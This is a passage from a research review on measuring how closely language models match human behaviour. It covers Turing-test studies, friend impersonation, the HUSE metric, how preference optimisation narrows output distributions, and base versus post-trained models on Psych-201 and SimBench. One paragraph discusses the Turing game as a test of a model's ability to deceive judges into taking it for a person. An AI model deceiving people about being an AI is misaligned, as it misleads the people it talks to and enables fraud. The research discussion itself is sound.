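Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish in May 2026, with no time limit. In each game, a judge typed questions to a person and the model and saw their answers to each question together. Judges had to ask at least three questions before their final verdict, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

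Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail because it had probably seen far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

This is weaker evidence of a pass than it looks. With 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, counting an undecided verdict as half right. The judges were not also tested on a weak program, which would have shown what they could detect. The prompt also told the model how long the person's answer was, which removed length as a clue the judges might have used.

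The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided, which is more errors than random guessing would be likely to produce. The judges had noticed a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, since the model's Finnish was often the more colloquial. Something similar happened in the game that Jannai and colleagues ran, where the bots had instructions to make mistakes. In about 26,000 chats with bots in which somebody commented on spelling, players identified the bot 54.7% of the time, compared with 60% in general.

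### Groups of strangers and pairs of friends

In the tests so far, a judge asks questions and players answer them. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put four participants at a time into a three-minute group chat with no set topic, without telling them how many were human. Afterwards everyone, including the models, had to name the humans. Seventeen people and 19 agents built on four small open models took part.

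People scored 72% for accuracy and the models 47%, but it is hard to know how good 72% is. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, in which case a random guess would be right one time in eight. They also report that only half of the participants whom people named as human were human, so if the 72% instead counts each participant separately, someone who labelled everybody a machine would have scored about the same.

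The models were recognizable in a group by differences that a one-to-one interview can hide. Imitating a person well in a group includes saying very little, and people wrote only about five words per message. The models wrote more than three times as many words per message, sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made half as many spelling mistakes.

Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder test, in which a machine must pass for a particular person among people who know them. In their Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with a friend and with an impersonator of that friend. The players discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes. The rules forbid questions like "What did I give you for your birthday?", which would end the game immediately.

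The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play without a machine. Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old. The impersonator could search 434,085 messages to and from him, and its prompt included a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

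Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that a machine was involved. When the machine played the author and another friend tried to impersonate him, judges chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds. When the author played himself against the machine, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds, giving the machine a win rate of 35% (95% interval about 18% to 57%). Wellyanto and colleagues say that none of these results differs significantly from chance.

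In the all-human rounds, close friends could hardly tell each other apart in a chat about an elephant, so the game may not be sensitive enough to expose a mediocre impersonator, whether human or machine. It also lacks a weak baseline like ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen used to check that judges could spot a poor imitation. The friends' comments still suggest some ways the machine differed from the author. They complained that it overused his emojis and catchphrases, and one noticed that it let an insult pass when the real author "would've pushed back".

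How well the judge knows the person probably matters a great deal. Wellyanto and colleagues cite the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of a volunteer's messages failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

### When the model wins more than half its games

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of its games. Jones and Bergen explain this seemingly paradoxical result by how judges decide. They compare each player with their own ideas of how people and AIs write, and a model can seem more human by those standards than a real person does.

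A score of 73% is weaker evidence that a model matches people than a score of 50%. Reversing all the judges' verdicts would have correctly identified the human in 73% of games, so the conversations differed in a way the judges could see. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier result, arguing that, by the logic of the test, a machine's best possible score should not exceed 50%.

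Jones and Bergen reply that some people also have a manner that strikes others as especially human, and that they too would win most of their games. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model can pass for a person, but not of the claim that it resembles people in general, because players drawn at random from the population would win half their games on average. GPT-4.5 played the same young introvert every time, which is the problem Aher and colleagues raised about the program that always imitated one teenager.

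The drinks example shows how a judge can reward the wrong model. People choose tea, coffee and water 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A judge sees one answer from a person and one from a model, picks the more typical answer as the human one, and tosses a coin if they are the same. The model wins when the judge picks its answer. Consider the model that always answers tea. In 60% of trials the person says tea too, and the model wins half of those. In the other 40%, the person says coffee or water and the model wins every time. Its win rate is 30% + 40% = 70%.

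| Model | Total variation distance from people | Win rate with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 0.40 | 70% |
| 60/30/10 (exact match) | 0 | 50% |
| 50/30/20 | 0.10 | 43.5% |
| Uniform guess | 0.27 | 33% |

The model furthest from the human distribution gets the highest win rate, so a developer who used this judge to choose a model would pick it over a perfect match. The judge's choice is reasonable, because with a single answer from each player and no knowledge of the model, tea is the better guess for what a person would say. Ten answers from each player would let the judge tell them apart, since ten people would all say tea only about 0.6% of the time.

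### Adding the model's own probabilities

Showing judges many answers at once is expensive, and with free text they might still not notice what is missing. Hashimoto and colleagues built a cheaper alternative, a classifier that uses crowd workers' ratings and the model's probabilities. They call its score HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation.

The best possible classifier needs only two numbers, the probability that people would write the text and the probability that the model would. Hashimoto and colleagues get the second from the model, take its logarithm and divide by the length of the text. The human probability is unknown, so they replace it with the average rating of how typical the text is. On a set of Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each comment occurred.

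Each text then becomes a point on a graph with two axes. A simple program uses the 16 nearest points to guess whether a person or the model wrote each text, and HUSE is twice the program's error rate. A score of 1 means the program cannot tell human text from model text, and 0 means it always can.

Suppose ten drinks are equally popular, and a model always names tea. Raters find all ten equally typical, so a program that has only their ratings is wrong half the time, and the model gets a perfect score of 1. But the model gives tea a probability of 100% and every other drink 0%. A program that also has these probabilities attributes tea to the model and every other drink to people. It is wrong only about the one person in ten who says tea, which is 5% of all the answers, so HUSE is 0.1.

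Hashimoto and colleagues found that lowering the temperature affected a model that wrote replies to Reddit comments much as it had affected the headline model. The score from human ratings alone, which they call quality, rose from 0.56 to 0.92, while HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49. Diversity, which they define as 1 plus HUSE minus quality, fell from 1.00 to 0.57.

Like any classifier used in practice, HUSE can show that a model's text differs from human text, but not that the two are close. It also needs the model's probability and 20 human ratings for every text. Hashimoto and colleagues applied it to single sentences. Applying it to a ten-minute conversation would be much harder, because raters would have to judge how typical the whole exchange was.

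### What judge tests are good for

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. For some purposes, that is the right thing to measure. If a model put two stray spaces after every message, a classifier could identify it, but the spaces would not matter to a trainee practising on a simulated patient. Judges weigh differences by whether people notice them, which no formula for the distance between distributions does. Judges can also look for weaknesses that the researcher never thought of.

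However, the result depends on who the judges are. A win rate is an average over the people who took part, and most of them had little practice and no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for accuracy and letting judges learn from feedback. Human judges could probably improve, since Claude Opus 4.6 picked the all-human dialogue from a pair about 78% of the time in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026). But with spoken conversations, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges were 73% accurate, while nine AI models averaged 45%. Judges' expectations also change, so the same model may start to lose once Finns learn that chatbots can write colloquially.

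Another objection is that the game tests lying. The machine has to deceive the judge, while the person only has to be honest, so a model that reliably says it is an AI fails even if the rest of its conversation seems human. For anyone worried about fraud, though, the ability to deceive is what to measure. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people, and that we should be less sure who we are talking to online.

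The setting of a Turing test limits its use for evaluating simulations, because the people in it are trying to prove that they are human, which few customers, patients or survey respondents ever do. A model could match people's small talk perfectly and still buy too often, give up too rarely or hold the wrong mix of opinions. A judge reading one of Chen's simulated matchmaking chats, for example, would have had little reason to object.

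## How preference optimisation changes the distribution

A judge who picks the more typical of two answers will prefer a model that always gives the most common answer to one that matches the human distribution exactly. Preference optimisation trains models on similar choices, and it can make their outputs match the human distribution less closely in two ways. It can narrow the model's distribution, so the model gives fewer different answers. It can also shift the distribution towards answers people like to read, which may not be the ones they would write.

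### The distribution that training aims for

RLHF and DPO pursue the same objective. Let pᵢ be the probability that the starting model gives answer i, qᵢ the probability after training, and rᵢ the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β KL(q‖p)

The sum is the average reward, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalises moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model earns the most reward by giving only the highest-reward answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, a model that only maximises reward will always give the first.

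Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum with the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

−β Σ qᵢ ln( qᵢ / (pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)) )

The products pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) do not generally sum to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*). Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is q*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. When the starting model matches the human distribution exactly, ideal training preserves the match only if every answer has the same reward.

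The rewards come from the raters' choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The formula for q* raises these odds to the power 1/β. They become 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5, and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way.

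The table applies the formula to a model that starts with the human distribution of 60% tea, 30% coffee and 10% water.

| What raters prefer | β | Tea | Coffee | Water | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drinks equally | any | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Tea to each alternative, 73% of the time | 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 |
| Tea to each alternative, 73% of the time | 0.5 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.32 |
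| Tea to each alternative, 73% of the time | 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.40 |
| Each drink in proportion to its popularity | 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.18 |
| Each drink in proportion to its popularity | 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.29 |
| Water to each alternative, 73% of the time | 0.5 | 37% | 18% | 45% | 0.35 |

Raters who choose in proportion to popularity prefer tea to coffee 67% of the time, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. The reward that fits their choices is the logarithm of each drink's share, so the optimal model gives each drink a probability proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), where p is the drink's share. At β = 1, this is proportional to the square of the share. The model therefore answers tea too often, even though the raters' choices reflect the human distribution exactly, because popularity counts once in the starting model and again in the reward.

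In the last row, training shifts the distribution without narrowing it. Raters might prefer water because it sounds like healthy advice, even though few of them drink it at breakfast. The trained model's answers are more varied than people's (an entropy of 1.04, compared with 0.90), so a measure of diversity alone would show an improvement. But their distribution is further from people's than that of the model that says tea 92% of the time.

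### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

Researchers often blame narrowing on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training on human answers minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. Lambert calls this objective mode-covering (others say mass-covering) because it heavily penalises the model for missing answers that people give. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence from its target distribution. This makes it mode-seeking, meaning the model can concentrate on one common answer and ignore others.

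The difference between the mass-covering and mode-seeking objectives matters when a model cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target P is 60/30/10 and a very limited model Q can produce only a 67/33/0 split or equal shares. The mass-covering objective, KL(P‖Q), is infinite for the 67/33/0 split and 0.201 for equal shares, so minimising it gives equal shares. The mode-seeking objective, KL(Q‖P), is 0.105 for the 67/33/0 split and 0.241 for equal shares, so minimising it gives the 67/33/0 split, which leaves out water, the 10% answer.

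But a model that could reach 60/30/10 would score best on both directions of the divergence, so the direction doesn't explain the 92/6/2 split in the table. That split is the target itself, and a perfectly flexible model would also reach it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general and also shows that reversing the penalty to KL(p‖q) does not guarantee a mass-covering result. In the tea example with β = 0.5, the reversed penalty gives 85/11/4, which is only a little closer to the human split.

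### Raters' taste for typical text

Real raters seem to produce an effect like the one in the table's popularity row, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model. Among equally useful answers, the optimum is then proportional to p^(1 + α/β), so any positive α sharpens the distribution.

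To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the drinks would go from 60/30/10 to about 80/18/2.

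This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but not that they do so irrationally. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be more predictable. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate doesn't directly predict how much a model's outputs will narrow on long texts.

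If models replace human raters, the bias could reinforce itself, with each generation of judges rewarding more predictable writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this effect in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. Post-training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by the other family's base model. But when the models were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out growth of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair.

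### How much narrowing comes from preferences

Preference optimisation is only one stage of post-training, and measurements suggest that supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, often narrows models more. In the stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected, nearly all the increase in predictability came from supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu-70B, on a scale where 0% means that all the poems have the same meaning. Diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

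The most detailed comparison is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested questions. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The Think models learned to reason from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

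| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, perhaps because the Think models had little diversity left before DPO. The Instruct models also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so their first diversity figure includes some recovery from an earlier collapse. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

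The large losses in supervised fine-tuning are consistent with it covering its whole target, because that target is the distribution of its training examples. If two models wrote all the examples, the target is how those models write. A mass-covering objective preserves the spread of human responses only when the examples come from people in the right proportions.

Diversity collapsed more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's stories became more alike even though its vocabulary became more varied, so counting distinct phrases would not have detected the change.

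### Rewards for correct answers

Training on verifiable answers differs in that a program checks each answer, so raters' tastes don't affect the reward. If every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one scores 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 40% of the time, by another 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. At β = 0.1, the wrong answers almost vanish and the two methods rise to about 80% and 20%. The ratio between them stays at 4 to 1 even if β is lowered further.

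Preference optimisation makes answers less varied partly by reducing mistakes, which is what the developer wanted. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in diversity remained, so most of the loss was a narrowing of the correct answers themselves. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

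Training can also narrow the distribution more than the formula predicts. *SAGE* (2026) describes probability concentrating on the lines of reasoning that the starting model already favored. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the theoretical optimum preserves the ratios between them, so any change in those ratios has to come from the training process. For example, a rare method may never appear in the samples. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't specify a ratio. In the Instruct models, which had no KL penalty in their final stage, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school-level mathematics problems.

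For simulated pupils, who need to make real pupils' mistakes, removing wrong answers is itself a problem.

### Preference collapse and proposed corrections

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) set a different target, the shares implied by the raters' preferences. Standard RLHF misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because the starting model's imbalance carries over. For example, if the starting model gives coffee 1% and tea 99%, but raters prefer coffee 80% of the time, the trained model still gives coffee only about 4% at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the RLHF objective is itself biased.

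Their correction replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum proportional to exp(r). This initially worked badly with real text, because most possible strings of words are nonsense and a bonus for variety makes a model more likely to produce them. The small model OPT-1.3B stopped writing readable sentences. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the bonus only for responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. This brought the models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, as measured by KL divergence.

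*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards answers that are likely under the starting model. Each part has its own weight, so a developer can increase diversity by raising the entropy weight alone. In the ideal case, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the standard model at a higher temperature.

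GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, raises the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. The table compares each method's target distribution when raters prefer tea to each alternative 73% of the time.

| Method | Tea | Coffee | Water | Total variation distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 0.5 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.32 |
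| Entropy bonus only (Xiao and colleagues) | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.11 |
| Split penalty, with entropy weight 1 and likelihood weight 0.5 | 71% | 18% | 11% | 0.12 |
| MARA, if all three drinks count as good | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.27 |

All three corrections bring the model's answers closer to people's in this example, but none is designed to match the human distribution. With the entropy bonus, the model chooses water twice as often as people do, because raters like coffee and water equally. MARA is useful for finding many good solutions to a problem, but it would be poorly suited to simulating survey responses.

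A reward can be designed to produce the human distribution. If hᵢ is the human share of answer i, the reward β ln(hᵢ/pᵢ) has exactly h as its optimum, provided the starting model gives every human answer some probability. For a model that starts at 50/30/20, this reward is positive for tea, zero for coffee and negative for water. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving it, so that the model's answers spread in proportion to the original rewards. If those rewards were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model at 60/30/10 would receive a scaled reward of 1 for every drink, and the rewards would not push it away from those shares. Both methods require knowing or estimating the human shares, which preference data do not contain.

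Zhang and colleagues change only the prompt. Their method, verbalised sampling, asks the model for several responses with a probability for each. On the poems from Tulu-70B after DPO, it kept diversity at about 30%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompts. Using records of real conversations, they also had models play people being asked to donate to a children's charity. With verbalised sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the real spread of donations about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human side of such conversations, although its language was still more complex than people's. The method seems to recover variety that the base model learned from its training text, so it can help only as far as that variety resembles the variety in the population of interest.

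### Shifting towards what people like to read

None of these methods for restoring variety would correct a reward that favors the wrong kind of answer. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) studied one such shift, in tone. Their score, HumT, uses the old language model GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of this ratio, and it is positive for "Hello!" and negative for computer code. Texts that human annotators labelled as human-like had significantly higher scores.

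Cheng and colleagues applied the score to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets that mark some answers as preferred to others. The preferences came from people in four of the datasets and from GPT-4's ratings in the fifth, UltraFeedback. In all five, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average. They suggested a human speaker 4% less strongly on PRISM, which has many questions about values, 2% less on another dataset and about 1% less on the other three. For greetings, the preferred answers were 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

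Human-written texts scored higher than model outputs for the same prompts, so training a model on a preference for lower scores makes its outputs less like human writing. In an experiment that supports this, Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, and its tone became less human-like.

They trained another copy, called DumT, on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was also the less human-like one, and its score fell further. DumT scored 0.70 on RewardBench, a test of whether a model favors better answers, compared with 0.65 for the original and 0.67 for the randomly trained copy. Part of that gain may reflect bias in the test, since in one set of mathematics questions the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. Annotators also compared answers from DumT and the original to 500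 prompts where the two differed noticeably in tone. They preferred DumT for 40% and the original for 36%, which is not a significant difference. The preference for a less human tone therefore seems weak when tone is the main difference between answers.

The annotators' comments help explain this. Some liked the original's friendliness, but others found the pleasantries wordy or objected to an AI implying it was sorry. These are reasonable complaints about an assistant, but they don't apply to a simulated customer or patient, who should sometimes be wordy and apologetic. Preference data that improves an assistant could therefore make these simulations less realistic.

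Cheng and colleagues have another reason to want a less human tone. Higher human-likeness (HumT) scores correlated with language associated with social closeness (0.87), low status (0.80), women (0.47) and warmth (0.45). Earlier research links closeness and warmth in chatbots to overreliance and emotional dependence, and Cheng and colleagues argue that combining feminine and low-status language reinforces stereotypes. The correlations don't measure harm to users, and some of them arise partly because the measures overlap. For example, "She said" counts towards both the human-likeness score and the femininity score.

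Preference data also can't fully explain a model's tone. Model outputs scored higher than ordinary web text, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to post-training and the conversational setting. Teaching a base model to chat may make it sound more like a person, even if training on choices between two chatty answers then makes it sound slightly less like one.

### What the formula cannot settle

The formula holds for a model that can represent any distribution and is trained until it reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier and uses an imperfect reward model. It also adjusts one network for millions of prompts, so a change that helps on one question can alter the answers to another. The reward gap and β are therefore not enough to predict the final distribution.

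The drinks examples also assume that the starting model matches people. If it doesn't, preference optimisation can improve the match. Suppose a model starts at 30% tea, 30% coffee and 40% water, a total variation distance of 0.30 from people. With the same 73% preference for tea and β = 1, it would move to 54% tea, 20% coffee and 26% water, a distance of 0.16. In theory, then, preference optimisation isn't guaranteed to preserve the human distribution, but this doesn't show that post-trained models are further from people than base models. To find out, researchers have to take versions of the same model from before and after each training stage and compare them all with the same sample of people.

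## Are post-trained models closer to people than base models?

Two large studies have compared base and post-trained versions of the same models with people, with seemingly conflicting results. Binz and colleagues found that the base model was closer to people in almost every pair they tested. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the larger post-trained models scored higher than their base versions, in one case by 15 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained the models' answers.

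### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues collected data from behavioural experiments through a public call and combined it into a dataset called Psych-201. It holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including memory tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and economic games. Each entry is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. In one transcript, the participant has to press E if a string of letters is a word and R if it isn't. The participant correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" and "westscheme" and E for "bloodshed", but mistakenly presses R for "seaplane".

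The researchers gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the person's responses, given everything before it. The score is the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. A model scores well on "seaplane" only if it gave an error a reasonable probability. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, or a probability of about 21% for a typical response.

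The main comparison covered three families of open models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues measured the gap between a base model and its post-trained version with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people, by an average d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

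These effects are small, since all three averages are below the d of 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than one from the base model 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The reason to take the result seriously is that it is consistent across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training. Cohen's d can also make a consistent loss look minor, because it divides the average difference by the spread of the scores, and that spread is wider when some people are much harder to predict than others whichever model is used.

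Newer post-trained models fall further short of their own base models, at least in the Qwen family. For instruction-tuned models, the gap averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a new assistant isn't necessarily less human-like than an old one.

In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' most likely response matched the person's choice less often than base models' did. Post-training had therefore also changed which response was most likely. If it had only narrowed the distribution, as the theory of preference optimisation predicts, the most likely response would have stayed the same. The check doesn't show how much of the worse match with human responses comes from narrowing and how much from the change in the most likely response.

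Telling the models about the participant made almost no difference. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02, and it stayed negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Perhaps the transcripts already contain most of what a model can use. A person's responses, about 125 on average, probably reveal more about how they play a gambling game than their age does.

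### Predicting the answers of groups

SimBench tests how well a model predicts a group's response distribution from a description of the group in the prompt. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality tests, choices between lotteries and ratings of jokes. The participants came from more than 130 countries. Every question is multiple choice and stands alone, so the model has no earlier answers to learn from. There are 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

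The 45 models tested ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They were scored on a scale where a uniform guess gets 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, with an average total variation distance of 0.19 from people's responses, compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Ten models scored below zero. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before answering.

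The table shows all 13 pairs of base and post-trained models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
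| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |

Post-training raised the scores of seven of the eight models with at least 12 billion parameters and lowered the scores of all five smaller models.

Hu and colleagues also scored OLMo-2 models at the stages between the base and final versions. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 15.9 to 11.3, and preference optimisation with DPO then raised it to 19.8. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 13.8 to −20.5, and DPO raised it to 9.4. DPO lowered the score only in the smallest model, from −11.4 to −19.6. Preference optimisation therefore didn't consistently make predictions worse on this test, and most of the initial decline came from supervised fine-tuning.

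The effect of post-training also depended on how much people agreed. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions into 25 bins by the entropy of the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Where nearly everyone agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The drinks example, with its 60/30/10 split, has an entropy of 0.82, so post-training should make little difference to it.

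The correlation between human entropy and the gain was −0.94 across 25 averages, and averaging removes most of the scatter between individual questions.

Base models may lead on divisive questions partly because flat distributions have an advantage when people's answers are evenly spread. In a regression by Hu and colleagues, the base models' total variation distance from human responses fell by about 0.25 as human entropy went from 0 to 1, while the post-trained models' distance rose by 0.10. The base models' lead is therefore weak evidence that they had learned how opinion was divided.

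A mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the rest, gives a rough estimate of the effect of narrowing. Post-training lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In the fitted model, a full unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the narrowing subtracted 1.74 points. Everything else about post-training added 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues suggest that the 6.46 comes from following instructions better and reasoning better about the group in the prompt.

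But that 6.46 also includes a change in method. The base models' distributions came from their token probabilities, and the post-trained models' came from percentages they were asked to state, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model type. The 1.74 is uncertain for the same reason. Stated percentages are usually flatter than token probabilities, so the answers a post-trained model would give have probably narrowed more than the 0.11 suggests.

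### What the method of asking contributes

Hu and colleagues also read the token probabilities of post-trained models, to justify asking these models for percentages instead. Every post-trained model scored lower this way than when asked for percentages, and many scored far below zero. Base models did reasonably well with token probabilities. So when both kinds of model were measured the same way, the SimBench results favored base models, as the Psych-201 results did.

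*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that the results depended heavily on how the models were asked to respond. On General Social Survey questions, the models' Jensen–Shannon divergence from people was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they estimated the whole distribution.

The drinks example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 60% of people choose tea, 30% coffee and 10% water, and a base model's token probabilities are 45%, 30% and 25%. The post-trained version's token probabilities are 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, but when asked what share of people choose each drink, it estimates 55%, 33% and 12%. The table gives each distribution's total variation distance from the human one and the average negative log-likelihood of human answers under it.

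| What the researcher reads | Distance from people | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model's stated percentages | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Base model's token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Post-trained model's token probabilities | 0.38 | 1.80 |

A SimBench-style comparison uses the first two rows and favours post-training, while one like that on Psych-201 uses the last two rows and favours the base model.

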